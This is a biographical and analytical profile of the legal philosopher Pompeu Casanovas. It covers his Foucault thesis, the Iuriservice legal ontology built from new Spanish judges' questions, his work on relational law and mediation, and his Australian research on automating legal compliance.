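# Pompeu Casanovas: legal philosopher of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, IIIA-CSIC and La Trobe University

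## Education, first posts and the move from philosophy to artificial intelligence

Pompeu Casanovas Romeu is a Catalan philosopher of law who studies how computers can represent legal rules and how law can govern what computers do. He founded the Institute of Law and Technology of the Autonomous University of Barcelona (IDT-UAB) and, according to his author's note at The Conversation, headed it from 2005 to 2020. From 2017 to 2021 he was a research professor at La Trobe University in Melbourne. He now works at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council (IIIA-CSIC) in Bellaterra, near Barcelona.

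Casanovas started in philosophy of law, the study of what law is, what distinguishes a legal rule from a custom or a threat, and why anyone should obey it. Sociologists of law study what people do with law, including how judges decide, how lawyers advise and how citizens settle their disputes or avoid them. Researchers in "AI and law" build programs that store, retrieve or reason with legal knowledge. Their field differs from information technology law, in which lawyers apply the law to such things as patents and domain names. All these fields have to deal with the "rule of law", the principle that those who hold power must act under public, general rules that bind them too and that independent courts enforce. The Catalan term is *estat de dret*, literally "state of law". Casanovas (2025), in *Ètica i ecosistemes jurídics*, a collection of his essays, writes that he has long preferred the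 plural, "state of rights".

### Training and posts

Casanovas took two degrees at the Autonomous University of Barcelona (UAB) in 1981, law on 17 November and philosophy and letters on 4 December, according to the university's research portal. His doctorate, of 28 August 1987, is also in philosophy and letters, although his supervisor, Juan Ramón Capella, was a legal theorist. Capella's textbook *Fruta prohibida* (2008, first published in 1997) approaches law and the state through both history and theory.

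The thesis was about Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian who studied how a period comes to count some statements (about madness or punishment, for instance) as knowledge and to exclude others. Its title translates as "The aesthetics of knowledge in Michel Foucault: genesis of an idealist historical pragmatics". Pragmatics is the study of what speakers do when they say something in a particular setting, so Casanovas was classing Foucault's work as an account of statements as acts that people performed at a certain time and place. He also called it idealist, which here most likely means that Foucault explained history through discourse and gave too little weight to the material conditions in which people speak. "Aesthetics" suggests that Casanovas interpreted Foucault mainly through questions of form. A title is thin evidence for the argument of a whole thesis, but Casanovas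 was already treating knowledge as something people do more than a decade before he taught anything about computers.

The UAB portal has another doctoral entry, in anthropology at the University of Barcelona, from 2017 to 2022. This is good evidence that he studied for a second doctorate, but it is unclear whether he obtained it. Unlike the entry for his 1987 doctorate, this one gives no award date. The only thesis on the portal is the one on Foucault, though a thesis defended at another university might not appear there.

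His first teaching post was as an assistant at UAB, from October 1982 to September 1983. He then spent seven years at the University of Barcelona, as a course lecturer until 1987, an associate professor until February 1990, and a *profesor titular*, a tenured rank, until 30 September 1990. The portal gives no date for his return to UAB, but it lists no other university until Deakin, in Australia, in 2016, so he probably returned for the academic year that began in the autumn of 1990. He became professor of philosophy and sociology of law at UAB, a title given in Revista IDEES's author's note, *Pompeu Casanovas*. Neither the note nor the portal gives a date for the appointment.

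### Law as practice and law as norms

The chair's joint title, philosophy and sociology, fits Casanovas's view that students of law should study not only its texts but also law at work, as knowledge that judges, lawyers and ordinary people use. In 2025 he traced one half of his research to "an empirical vocation", and his earlier work supports this retrospective judgement. Soon after 2000, for example, he read a paper on networks and patterns of conduct in contemporary law at a philosophers' meeting on law, in the session on the sociology of legal practice. In a 2004 article (abstract on PhilPeople), he and his co-authors complained that most computer models of legal concepts rested on "dogmatic and normative knowledge", meaning the rules as jurists set them out. They wanted to model professional experience as well.

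Many legal theorists instead treat law as a system of norms, and their main question about any norm is whether it is valid, meaning that a body with the power to make it did so in the prescribed way. *Los problemas sociales y el orden jurídico*, an essay for law students by a critic of this view, describes it as the unquestioned starting point of the dominant theories and of teaching in law faculties. The work of Josep Joan Moreso, a former rector of Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona, is a good example of what the approach can achieve. According to his UPF profile, he has studied the structure and dynamics of legal systems using deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

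These theorists have a serious argument against the empirical approach. Suppose a sociologist finds that most judges in a city ignore a notice period set by statute. The sociologist can report the habit, but saying that the judges are getting the law wrong requires a norm that holds whether or not they follow it, and watching judges cannot supply one. An account of law drawn only from practice would therefore have trouble telling a rule from a widespread mistake.

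In 2025, Casanovas criticized philosophers of ethics, politics and law for seldom checking what they assert. Jurists do check, he wrote, because they care what happens to the society they regulate, but they don't test what their doctrine holds to be "legally valid". He cited Giambattista Vico, the early eighteenth-century Neapolitan philosopher, who faulted Hugo Grotius for missing the difference between the natural law of peoples and the natural law of philosophers.

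The complaint is fair when a jurist makes a claim about effects, for instance that a new statute will reduce litigation. It has less force against claims about validity. Nobody needs to study behaviour to check whether parliament passed a statute by the proper procedure, and the answer does not change if everyone ignores the statute. The two approaches could coexist for a long time in a law faculty, but someone building a legal computer program must decide whether to put in the text of the rules or what practitioners know about using them.

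### The Open University course and Danièle Bourcier

Casanovas dates his start in artificial intelligence to a course on AI and law that he taught at the Open University of Catalonia (UOC). The university's law department created the course around the turn of the century. The UOC opened in Barcelona in 1995 as a foundation of the Catalan government and a business consortium, and it teaches entirely online. It keeps a small permanent staff and hires academics from the other Catalan universities to write materials and run courses.

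Casanovas (2005), in *Teaching Artificial Intelligence and Law in Spain (position paper)*, describes the programme as it started in 2001. Law undergraduates took an introductory course. Doctoral students took a more specialised one on globalisation, legal pluralism and the semantic web, a set of techniques for labelling web data with their meaning so that programs can link them. The doctoral course was part of a programme on the information society directed by the sociologist Manuel Castells. Casanovas wrote that the AI and law programme was, to his knowledge, the first in Spain. That may well be right for teaching, but research had begun much earlier. In a later article he credits Enrique Pérez-Luño and the logician Miguel Sánchez-Mazas, whose program *Ars Judicandi* dates from 1987, with an early Spanish school of legal computing, and he counts two doctoral theses on the subject from the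 1980s.

Danièle Bourcier, a French researcher who worked on the computer processing of legal language, guided Casanovas into the technical literature. In 1991 she and two colleagues had presented a neural network, a program that learns from examples, for applying municipal rules on noise. Casanovas calls her work a fundamental support and says that she was very present in the first stage of research at IDT-UAB. In 2003 the UOC's press published a 200-page manual, *Inteligencia artificial y Derecho* (Bourcier, 2003). Casanovas later listed it under both their names, but the library catalogue names Bourcier as the author and Casanovas, who also wrote the introduction, as the editor.

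Seven years later he gave his own view of the field in *Inteligencia artificial y derecho*, an article with almost the same title, which he presents as a personal account rather than a scientific one. He writes that the first legal expert systems, programs that answer questions from a store of specialist knowledge, had been somewhat disappointing in practice, and he sums up the usual reaction of jurists and social scientists as "intellectually brilliant, unfortunately useless". He attributes much of the difficulty to what the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Engineers have to obtain an expert's knowledge before they can model it, and it is not clear that this knowledge exists anywhere as a fixed body that they could copy. Casanovas says that knowledge acquisition especially interested his group. This interest fits his earlier position,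 because if what lawyers know lies partly in their practice, someone has to collect it there.

### Herbert Simon and the labyrinth

Casanovas found a theory for this work in Herbert A. Simon, the American social scientist who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where artificial intelligence got its name. In 2001 Casanovas published a forty-page essay on Simon, "Los laberintos de H.A. Simon" ("The labyrinths of H.A. Simon"), in a volume on law in social theory.

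Simon gives the example of a simple ant whose path across a beach is complicated because of the obstacles it has to go round. Casanovas (2010), in *Inteligencia artificial y derecho*, concludes that one should judge a program and its surroundings as a single system, and should not expect the program's inner workings to resemble the human reasoning whose results it reproduces. He also took from Simon the idea of "satisficing", or looking for a good enough solution when the best one is out of reach.

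He used the argument against Cass Sunstein, the American constitutional lawyer. In 2001 Sunstein had discussed HYPO, a program by Kevin Ashley that compared trade secret disputes with past cases. Sunstein denied that HYPO could reason by analogy as a real lawyer does, because it could not make value judgements. Casanovas calls this a typical mistake. He replies that nobody needs a program to reason like a judge, but that its results have to fit intelligently into the daily work of judges and lawyers, much as medical software extends doctors' ability to diagnose without replacing them.

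The reply is less of a refutation than it looks, because by Casanovas's own account Sunstein had accepted that HYPO was useful in the way a legal database is. They disagree about whether finding the relevant precedent is a neutral service. Two cases are alike only in some respect, and deciding which respect matters is a value judgement. Casanovas cites a different answer by the legal scholar Eric Engle, who argued in 2003 that Sunstein had overlooked programs that learn, which draw rules and principles from existing cases and so can make value judgements about new ones. Simon's comparison with the ant also has limits in law. An engineer may be content with a good result however the machine reached it, but a court has to give its reasons, and the losing party is entitled to the reasons that actually led to the decision.

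Casanovas appended to the 2001 essay his translation of a conversation in Buenos Aires between Simon and the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, which Simon had reproduced in his autobiography. Both men were fascinated by labyrinths. Simon said that he wanted to observe people at a fork and understand why they go left or right, and that people are no less free because their choices have causes. Borges answered that he had written his stories because he needed to, and that otherwise they would have been artificial exercises. Simon concluded that Borges had denied there was any abstract model beneath them. Casanovas found the encounter disappointing, and Simon's one attempt at a story in the manner of Borges "simply illegible". But he returned to the conversation in 2025 and argued that it ought to take place again, now that programs generate language and shape social behaviour.

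### Catalan intellectual history and the Vic Colloquia

Casanovas has also kept up what he calls his second line of research, the history of ideas in Catalonia. A note on him at the bookseller Bokus lists intellectual history first among his interests, ahead of legal theory and AI. He edited *Filosofia del segle XX a Catalunya*, a volume of lectures given in late 1999 by Bilbeny, Casals and colleagues, and contributed a portrait of Miquel Carreras, whom hardly anyone had thought of as a philosopher. Casanovas (2001) opens the portrait, *Miquel Carreras, filòsof del dret*, by asking whether Catalonia has so little philosophy that one must invent a new philosopher. He answers that Carreras was a real and original philosopher of law, strongly influenced by Central European thought.

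He co-edits the *Journal of Catalan Intellectual History* and wrote the 2017 editorial that opened its new stage at the publisher De Gruyter Open. In 2019 he edited *The Rise of Catalan Identity* with the literary scholars Montserrat Corretger and Vicent Salvador. The editors argue that the political conflict in Catalonia has deep cultural roots and that Catalan identity goes back to the early Middle Ages. Many historians of nationalism would dispute the second claim, because they regard national identity as a product of the last two or three centuries and would see the medieval material as something later nationalists used.

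Casanovas combines the two lines of research in his 2017 book *Sub lege pugnamus* ("We fight under the law"), whose subtitle runs from the Great War to big data. In the opening chapters he discusses how European intellectuals on both sides came to accept aggression as a form of culture between the wars and to build theories on it. He describes the 2025 essays as a complement to the book and a continuation of it.

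Many of those essays began as talks at the Vic Colloquia, the annual meeting of the Catalan Philosophical Society, which has gathered in the town of Vic since 1996 to discuss a theme chosen in advance, such as the city, beauty or law. Casanovas has taken part since the start of the millennium, and he often used the theme to discuss technology with philosophers. He presented a short piece on "Web 3.0" at the 2008 meeting, on modernity, and a paper with the legal scholar Marta Poblet at the 2020 meeting, on dialogue, about treating the Catalan language as a common good with the help of digital tokens. Dialogue also links his historical work to his legal theory. He maintains that the legal culture of medieval Catalonia already contained the idea of dialogue as a source and foundation of law, with roots in classical rhetoric, and he and Poblet based their account of mediation on dialogue.

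## The Institute of Law and Technology: modelling what judges know and how disputes are settled

IDT-UAB grew out of the Sociolegal Studies Group (GRES, from its Catalan initials), which began work at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) in 1992 and studied courts and legal culture. The university dates the institute's official foundation to 2005, as a research centre in the Department of Political Science and Public Law. But Núria Casellas, who took her doctorate at UAB in 2008, dates her research at the institute from 2003. She was most likely counting the last years of GRES, because the two names overlapped for a time. *Legal Scenario* (Casanovas, Poblet and colleagues, 2005), a project report from January 2005, calls the same fieldworkers "UAB-GRES researchers" on one page and "the IDT-UAB team" on another.

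The institute brought lawyers together with sociologists, political scientists and computer scientists. It relied largely on competitive grants and took part in 36 Spanish and European projects between 2005 and 2011. Casellas lists the European Commission and the Spanish ministries of education and industry among the funders. Companies often led the industrial projects. The security firm S21sec, for example, coordinated NEURONA, a system for checking whether an organisation complied with data protection law.

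According to IDT-UAB, its director is now Esther Zapater, a specialist in public international law and former dean of the law school. But the research portal of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona still lists Casanovas as director of the research group of the same name.

### What new judges ask

Casanovas believed that lawyers' knowledge lies partly in their practice, and he acted on this view at the institute. He wanted researchers to collect the knowledge that colleagues pass on to one another but seldom write down, and to put it into a form that a machine can use. He tested the idea on judges as part of SEKT (Semantically Enabled Knowledge Technologies), an EU project with thirteen partners, led by British Telecom. SEKT applied semantic web techniques to digital libraries, engineering and law. Casanovas dates the project 2003 to 2006, but Casellas says the work began in January 2004.

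For the legal part, his team and the Spanish software company iSOCO developed Iuriservice, a web program that gives newly appointed judges answers to practical questions. *Iuriservice* (Benjamins, Contreras Cino and colleagues, 2003) had already presented a first prototype. The program's central component was a legal ontology, a formal description of the concepts of a legal field and the relations between them. An early SEKT report and his 2004 article both criticised existing legal ontologies for mostly capturing theory. One of these, a 1994 ontology described in the survey *Computational Law* (2025), centres on "normative knowledge", which sorts behaviour into allowed and disallowed.

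New judges were a sensible group to start with. In Spain, a candidate typically spends up to four years after the law degree memorising material for the entrance examination, then attends the Judicial School. The new judge may then be sent to a small-town court that hears both civil and criminal cases. Each court also takes a week-long turn on duty (*guardia*), when it must handle every new criminal matter as it comes in. A judge who does not know what to do usually asks a more experienced one.

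To find out where the difficulties lay, the researchers first ran a survey with the Judicial School in 2002 and 2003. Trainees interviewed 130 recently appointed judges, and the researchers selected 141 senior magistrates for comparison. They then looked for words that the new judges used unusually often. The word *guardia* (being on duty) occurred 20 times in all the answers, 18 of them in the new judges' half. If the word had been scattered at random, the probability of finding at least 18 there would have been 0.0002 (from the hypergeometric distribution). The on-duty week was clearly a particular worry for beginners.

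For SEKT they went to the courts to interview judges. They drew a random sample of 150 from a Judicial School class of 248, who had been in office for about two years. The sample was spread across Spain in the same proportions as the class. Fourteen researchers trained in law, including Casanovas, Poblet, Casellas, Joan-Josep Vallbé and Emma Teodoro, did the interviews and had completed 111 by December 2004. Of the first 90 judges whose answers they coded, 94% took work home and only 3% never discussed their cases with anyone.

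In each interview, the researcher asked the judge to phrase the main problems of the job as concrete questions. Judges asked, for example, how to organise an identity parade if no people are available, and which judge should see someone who commits an offence in one district and is arrested in the next. The team collected more than 750 such questions, 163 of them about the on-duty week. The first survey had yielded about a hundred.

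### From questions to concepts

An ontology of this kind consists mainly of concepts, instances and relations. Concepts are general classes, such as "judicial body" or "procedural document". Instances are particular members of those classes, so a named type of court is an instance of "judicial body". Relations link instances to concepts or concepts to each other, and a program can follow them without understanding law. For example, a relation can record that the investigation is part of the criminal process.

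The researchers built theirs, the Ontology of Professional Judicial Knowledge, from the judges' questions. They treated each as a "competency question", one the finished system had to be able to handle. The legal experts picked out the significant terms in each question and debated whether each term should be a concept, recording the arguments for and against as their method required. They began with moderately general terms and added broader or narrower ones as needed. By January 2005 nearly 200 questions had produced about 50 concepts, 100 relations and more than 300 instances. *After Analysis* (Casanovas, Vallbé and colleagues, 2006) reports 104 concepts and 561 instances by July 2006. Six areas were complete by then: on-duty work, gender violence, minors, marital issues, immigration and property.

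Software can check a formal model for contradictions. Colleagues in Amsterdam used a program that added 26 rules of the form "nothing can be both A and B" to neighbouring concepts. The result was inconsistent, so the experts reviewed the rules one by one. They accepted 11, had doubts about 12 and rejected 3. They then added three of their own, such as that no proceeding is both civil and criminal, and the ontology with these 14 rules was consistent. However, the team was still arguing about some very basic concepts, such as "act" and "fact", which had been in the ontology from the beginning but were not among its thirty most stable concepts.

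Software was much less useful for finding concepts in the first place. The first extraction tool the team tried had no Spanish version, so they ran it in Italian. It returned "but", "how" and "says" as legal concepts, along with "police" and "seizure of property". A later version handled Spanish better, but people still had to do most of the selection.

### One query in Iuriservice

Experienced magistrates at the Judicial School wrote the answers. One new judge had asked what to do when some women came to the court about their upstairs neighbour, an old woman with Alzheimer's disease who lived alone and might leave the gas on. The magistrates replied that the judge must inform the prosecutor, who can start proceedings to have the woman declared legally incapable. Meanwhile, a judge with jurisdiction can order protective measures after hearing the people affected. The magistrates also recommended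 alerting social services.

Suppose another new judge types: "A confused old man lives alone and the people next door think he will start a fire." A keyword search would find little, because the question does not contain "Alzheimer's" or "gas". Iuriservice, as the team designed it in 2005, searched in three stages. It first identified the area of law, in this case incapacity, so it could leave out questions on immigration or evictions. It then looked for words that the new question shared with the stored one, such as "old" and "alone". Finally, it measured how far apart the two questions' concepts were in the ontology, which the team called semantic distance. If someone had recorded that confusion and Alzheimer's are both possible grounds for incapacity, the two questions would be close despite their different wording. The judge would then see the stored question with its answer, other questions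 ranked by similarity, and related court judgments.

The Alzheimer's answer draws on both legislation and the magistrates' experience. It opens by citing two articles of the Civil Procedure Act, which contain the duty to tell the prosecutor and the power to protect the woman. The magistrates knew from experience that these articles were relevant, and their advice to call social services also came from experience. Casanovas and colleagues are therefore only partly right to say that no legal act or document contains the answer because it comes from experience. The example supports a more modest claim, that practitioners know how to get from a situation to the right rule. This knowledge is still what a beginner on duty most needs, and searching a database by keyword does not provide it.

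The team tested the matching with 155 queries against 119 stored questions on gender violence and children. Keywords alone found the right answer in 31% of cases. Adding semantic distance, using the ontology and its attached thesaurus, raised this to 63%, just above the project's target of 60%. An earlier version had reached 46%, and even the newer one would have left a judge without a useful answer to more than a third of questions.

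In late January 2007 ten trainee judges tried Iuriservice. On the first day they solved typical cases with their usual tools, and on the second day they solved others with Iuriservice as well. Across three cases the average time fell from 23 minutes to 12. All the judges rated the system as helpful. Some had already met one or two of the cases in court. The results are encouraging but weak, because the judges timed themselves, Iuriservice always came on the second day, when they had had some practice, and there was no separate control group. The team left the quality of the decisions for independent experts to assess later, so the published times don't show whether the decisions improved.

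The plan was to introduce Iuriservice at the Judicial School during 2007, with a new grant from the Spanish ministry, and later to offer it through the judiciary's intranet to all judges in their first post. At the end of 2006, Iuriservice held 120 questions with answers, although the magistrates had dealt with more than 350 of about 800.

### Cost, upkeep and language models

These figures also illustrate the most common objection to legal ontologies, which is that they take a lot of effort to build. Three years of work, fourteen interviewers and a team of magistrates produced 104 concepts and 120 usable answers, for one kind of judge in one country. *A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) describes building such models from scratch as costly and error-prone.

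The answers also go out of date. After Spain passed a new act against gender violence in December 2004, the magistrates had to revise some of the answers already in the system. Casanovas and his colleagues called the need to keep the answers "alive" their most obvious problem. Part of their response was to track successive versions of the ontology with software. They found that it became more stable over time, since new questions usually added instances and only occasionally a new concept. This is good evidence that the concepts do not need constant rebuilding, but the answers still go out of date when parliament changes the relevant law. A beginner who relies on an outdated answer may be worse off than one who rings a colleague.

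Large language models have since removed much of the original reason for the ontology. Without anyone entering the connection by hand, they can recognise that the confused old man and the woman with Alzheimer's raise the same legal problem. Three years of modelling would be hard to justify today if the only purpose were to match questions to stored answers.

Ontologies remain useful where someone has to check the reasoning. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a system still built around one. One part represents general legal rules and can be used for any legal compliance check, but developers must work out the other part afresh for each type of situation, so building ontologies still takes work. Language models may reduce that work. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025), which proposes several cooperating AI agents that work from formalised legal knowledge, cites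 a number of papers on using language models to construct ontologies. It also cites a study of how these models invent law, which is a good reason to check their output against a formal structure.

Casanovas wrote in 2025 that the semantic web was never artificial intelligence in the strict sense. He calls it computational engineering, concerned with relations between data, and thinks the two fields have converged only since 2017, when the architecture behind today's language models appeared. He also says that his group favoured a "hybrid" of human and artificial intelligence almost from the start. The human part of SEKT has arguably aged best. Language models learn mostly from what people have written down, and many of the answers that young judges wanted had not been written down until someone asked older judges for them.

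### Relational law and the White Book on Mediation

In 2006 the Judicial School began to define the skills of a good judge. Its list started with "relational" skills such as managing conflict, listening and empathy. Pascual Ortuño, one of the magistrates who wrote answers for Iuriservice, later worked with Casanovas on mediation, in which a neutral third person helps the parties reach their own agreement.

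Casanovas and Poblet had been developing a theory of such practices in a series of articles, including one in 2007 on emotions in online dispute resolution. Relational law, as Casanovas defines it, is the set of legal instruments and practices in which all participants relate to one another horizontally, whether the matter is private, administrative or criminal. He includes negotiation, mediation, restorative justice (in which offender and victim discuss how to repair the harm) and peace processes, as well as professional standards, technical protocols and codes of ethics. He argues that dialogue and joint reasoning are essential to how the rule of law works and how people come to enjoy their rights in practice.

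The category is very broad. It covers both neighbours who settle a noise dispute with a mediator and people bound by a technical protocol. The neighbours have at least talked to each other, but most people bound by a protocol had no part in writing it and can only accept it or stay away. Such a protocol may be horizontal among the engineers who negotiated it but quite vertical for everyone else.

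The main product of this approach was the White Book on Mediation in Catalonia, which Casanovas led from 2008 to 2011, according to The Conversation. Sixteen teams with more than a hundred researchers took part, and the la Caixa savings bank's foundation paid for it. Casanovas names Ortuño, Jaume Magre, Elena Lauroba and Imma Barral among those who made it possible. The Catalan Department of Justice published a first volume of materials in 2009, covering the concepts and fields of mediation, the profiles of mediators and indicators for measuring mediation. Casanovas regards the White Book as a turning point in his work and says that his later essays start from the relational perspective it developed.

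Meanwhile, IDT-UAB used the same method with mediators that it had used with judges. In the ONTOMEDIA project (2008–2010), it worked with the company XimetriX on a platform for online mediation. In 2009, Poblet, Casellas, Sergi Torralba and Casanovas published a core ontology of mediators' expert knowledge.

Spain passed a national act on civil and commercial mediation in 2012. Lauroba and Ortuño coordinated a volume on the act's effects, to which Casanovas contributed. A 2008 EU directive already required member states to legislate on mediation in cross-border disputes, so the timing alone is not evidence that the White Book led to the act.

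Mediation can also harm the weaker party. A tenant who cannot pay for a lawyer or wait long may accept a bad settlement from a landlord who can do both. A court would have to apply the tenant's legal rights, but a mediator cannot impose them. The agreement is also usually confidential, so the next tenant learns nothing from it. In a harder case, from the Iuriservice trial, a woman who has obtained a restraining order comes back a few days later and asks the judge to withdraw it. Someone who sees the relation between the parties as horizontal might simply respect her wish, but the judge has to consider whether she is acting under pressure. Spain's 2004 act on gender violence prohibits mediation in such cases.

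Casanovas calls dialogue a necessary but not a sufficient condition for governing digital society. He warns against being naive and observes that the power of states and corporations has only grown in the past twenty years. He proposes restoring a proportion between the horizontal and vertical dimensions of law. This concedes the main point of the objection, because the weaker party needs a court or a regulator in reserve. But "proportion" gives little guidance to a justice department, which has to decide which disputes should go to mediation and which to a judge.

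### Later projects and publications

In its later EU projects the institute has mostly advised on technology developed by others. IDT-UAB says it identifies the legal and ethical rules that apply to a project, assesses the risks and monitors compliance, with independent experts on an ethics board. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists SPIRIT (2018 to 2021), on identifying people from data while preserving privacy, ITFLOWS (2020 to 2023), on managing migration, and OPTIMAI, on manufacturing, as well as a joint doctorate in law, science and technology. Casanovas took part in all of these, but led only OntoROPA, a small three-month project in 2021 that returned to ontologies, using them to describe companies' records of how they process personal data. Teodoro, who had interviewed judges in Valencia for SEKT, became a specialist in the ethics of security technology and led the institute's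 part in OPTIMAI. Antoni Roig, a professor of constitutional law who works on privacy, took part in most of the same projects and has enrolled in a computer engineering degree. An ethics adviser inside a consortium can influence a design early, but the independent board is important because the adviser is also a partner with an interest in the project going ahead.

Casanovas is also a general co-editor of Springer's Law, Governance and Technology Series and of the *Journal of Open Access to Law*, based at Cornell University. Casellas's book on legal ontology engineering, a revision of her thesis on the judicial ontology, appeared in 2011 as volume 3 of the series. By April 2026 the series had reached volume 81, which includes a chapter by Casanovas and the computer scientist Pablo Noriega. The two also published an article on legal governance in the journal in 2022. Editors often publish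 in their own outlets, but such work is weaker evidence that the wider field accepts it than an article in a journal they do not edit.

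## Australia and La Trobe: how far legal compliance can be automated

From 2014 Casanovas held a series of posts in Australia while remaining a professor in Barcelona. He already knew Melbourne, where Poblet photographed a two-hour argument between two groups of people in August 2013. Casanovas (2024) reproduces the photograph in *On Ambiguity and the Expressive Function of Law* to show how much an outsider can learn about a dispute from posture alone. Bokus lists him as an honorary professor at the Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology (RMIT) from 2014. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona records a research fellowship at Deakin University from March 2016 to February 2017 and a research professorship at La Trobe University from March 2017 to December 2021.

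At La Trobe he belonged to the LawTech group. Much of his work in those years was for the Data to Decisions Cooperative Research Centre, a joint venture of the Australian government, universities and research bodies. Louis de Koker, a La Trobe law professor who writes on financial crime, led the centre's law and policy programme. Casanovas led its Project C, on how to share information automatically and lawfully. *Compliance by Design (CbD) and Compliance through Design (CtD)* (Casanovas and Hashmi, 2019) lists nine lawyers on the team, most of them at La Trobe. The computer scientists included Guido Governatori and Mustafa Hashmi of Data61, the data research arm of Australia's national science agency, and Víctor Rodríguez-Doncel of the Polytechnic University of Madrid. The team's client was the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission.

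### Spent convictions

Australians often need a certificate of their criminal record to get a job, and the authorities receive more than five million requests a year. Under the Crimes Act 1914, a person does not have to disclose a conviction once it is "spent". A conviction is spent if ten years have passed (five for a juvenile offender), the sentence was no more than 30 months in prison, the person has not reoffended in that time, and no statutory exclusion applies.

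A computer can work out when the waiting period for a conviction ends. If a court sentenced an adult to six months in prison in March 2008 and the person has not reoffended, the period ended in March 2018. But Jeff Barnes, a La Trobe lawyer on the team, found nineteen issues in the scheme that somebody had to decide before anyone could write code. For example, the act lets a person deny a spent conviction "on oath or otherwise", and "otherwise" might cover only acts that resemble an oath, or also a plain statement to an employer. The act also places duties on anyone who "could reasonably be expected to know" that the conviction is spent, and a date calculation cannot determine who that is.

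After the team had made these decisions, Governatori wrote more than two hundred formal rules for a proof of concept. Casanovas reports that the program still could not fill in every concept automatically, because the scheme refers to other laws that were not yet in a form the program could use. This is only one scheme, but Casanovas considers it cleanly drafted, and longer or messier statutes would probably need more such decisions.

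### Compliance by design and compliance through design

A company can check its business processes for legal breaches while they run or afterwards, and redesign them when it finds one, which is called compliance by detection. Compliance by design means building the rules into the process from the start. For instance, a bank's software might refuse to open an account until someone has verified the customer's identity.

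Casanovas, González-Conejero and de Koker surveyed tools for automating legal compliance in *Legal Compliance by Design (LCbD) and through Design (LCtD)* (2017). One of them, Regorous, follows each possible sequence of tasks in a business process. After each task it updates the facts, works out which obligations now apply, and records each one as fulfilled, broken or pending. It also checks whether the company has made up for any breach. The process is fully compliant if every sequence passes, and "weakly compliant" if at least one does.

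Casanovas and colleagues observe that automated checks test compliance with a model that someone has extracted from the law, not with the law itself. If that person misread the statute, a process could pass every test and still be illegal. They therefore proposed compliance through design, which keeps the formal checks and adds legal interpretation, supervising institutions and the relation between citizens and the law. They found an approach close to this in a study of subsidised taxis for elderly and disabled people around Eindhoven. Automated controls could make audits there cheaper and better, but an auditor still had to judge whether the controls were appropriate and worked as specified.

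The definition also includes "community-building", so it is hard to say what it would exclude. The spent convictions project makes the definition clearer. Compliance by design would cover Governatori's rules in that project but tends to leave out Barnes's nineteen issues.

De Koker's work on banks describes a different kind of failure, which he and Casanovas call over-compliance. A bank that fears penalties may close the accounts of customers who have done nothing wrong. Software designed only to avoid breaches could do the same much faster.

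### What the literature survey found

The 2017 paper drew on 280 publications, and the final survey covered nearly 900 articles. The team searched computer science databases such as IEEE Xplore and legal ones such as Westlaw and AustLII. In *Legal compliance through design*, Hashmi, de Koker and Casanovas (2018) reported early on that there were plenty of technical frameworks but little work on legal compliance as such. Researchers had concentrated on a few areas, mainly corporate and administrative law. In a 2016 review of the field, only 4% of the studies covered mentioned putting compliance into effect.

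The team divided regulation into four clusters to sort the articles. Hard law consists of binding rules, such as statutes and court rulings. Soft law covers standards and codes that no court will enforce. The other two clusters are policies, such as a company's internal rules, and ethics. The researchers then coded the literature under 327 concepts and 157 relations between them, and used standard similarity coefficients to measure how closely the concepts were associated. They concluded that compliance by design and compliance through design need separate treatment, because lawyers and businesses do not always mean the same requirements by "compliance".

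The survey is good evidence of a gap in the literature but much weaker evidence for the four clusters, because the team defined the clusters before sorting the articles into them. In June 2019, Casanovas and Hashmi noted that they still had not discussed any evaluation criteria.

### The meta-rule of law and linked democracy

Casanovas's larger aim, beyond making audits cheaper, was a "meta-rule of law" for the web of data, which he had proposed in a 2015 article. *Compliance, Regtech, and smart legal ecosystems*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues, uses the term for rule-of-law principles represented in a logic, an algorithm or a computer language. The chapter takes "meta" in its Greek sense of "after" or "beyond", so the term does not mean rules about rules.

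If a police officer looks up a neighbour's record out of curiosity, the ordinary rule of law allows the neighbour to complain and a court to punish the officer, but only if the neighbour finds out. A database designed on Casanovas's principle might require a case number before opening the record, and notify the neighbour later. The officer could still enter a false case number, so somebody independent would have to check it, and the agency that runs the database may be the body whose power the controls are supposed to limit. Casanovas and his co-authors want citizens to hold some of these controls, so that protection does not depend only on the state. They also acknowledge that the same techniques can be used to weaken people's rights.

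*Linked Democracy*, the 2019 book he wrote with Poblet and Rodríguez-Doncel, applies similar thinking to politics. It aims to connect citizens, institutions and knowledge much as the semantic web connects data. It draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, the American political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and water. Her eight principles for making such arrangements last include clear boundaries, rules that users help make, monitoring, and sanctions that start small.

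Ostrom and Sue Crawford also worked out how a habit can turn into a rule. People whose phone call drops may expect the caller to ring back, which is a shared strategy. If they come to think that the caller must ring back, it is a norm. Once there is a penalty for not doing so, it is a rule, even if no state is involved. This model is useful to programmers who simulate groups of artificial agents, but Casanovas and colleagues recognise that it is social and not legal. It can explain why people follow a rule, but it can't determine whether the rule is lawful. It is also harder to apply to an online platform, which may have hundreds of millions of users, than to a fishing village, where people know who the fishers are. For large systems, Ostrom proposed nesting small institutions inside bigger ones, but someone would still have to design these for the web.

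### The three-step method

In *A Three Steps Methodological Approach to Legal Governance Validation* (2024), Casanovas, Hashmi, de Koker and Ho-Pun Lam, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in Suzhou, try to turn these ideas into a procedure. They want to establish when a "smart legal ecosystem", in which people and machines interact under partly automated rules, deserves to be called legal.

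The designers of a platform first select the sources that apply to it from the four clusters. For a factory, these might be employment law, an information security standard, the company's own policies and a principle such as explicability. They also consider how binding each source is and how far it rests on dialogue between the people concerned.

In the second step, people interpret these sources, with ethics as a filter, and decide what to turn into formal rules. They then assess the result for four kinds of validity:

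- Positive validity is social acceptance of the rules.
- Empirical validity is the degree to which people and machines put them into practice.
- Formal validity is freedom from internal contradiction.
- Composite validity is a statistical index that combines empirical validity with measures such as effectiveness and fairness, judged against a threshold.

The combination is "ecological validity", which belongs to the regulatory model as a whole and not to any single norm.

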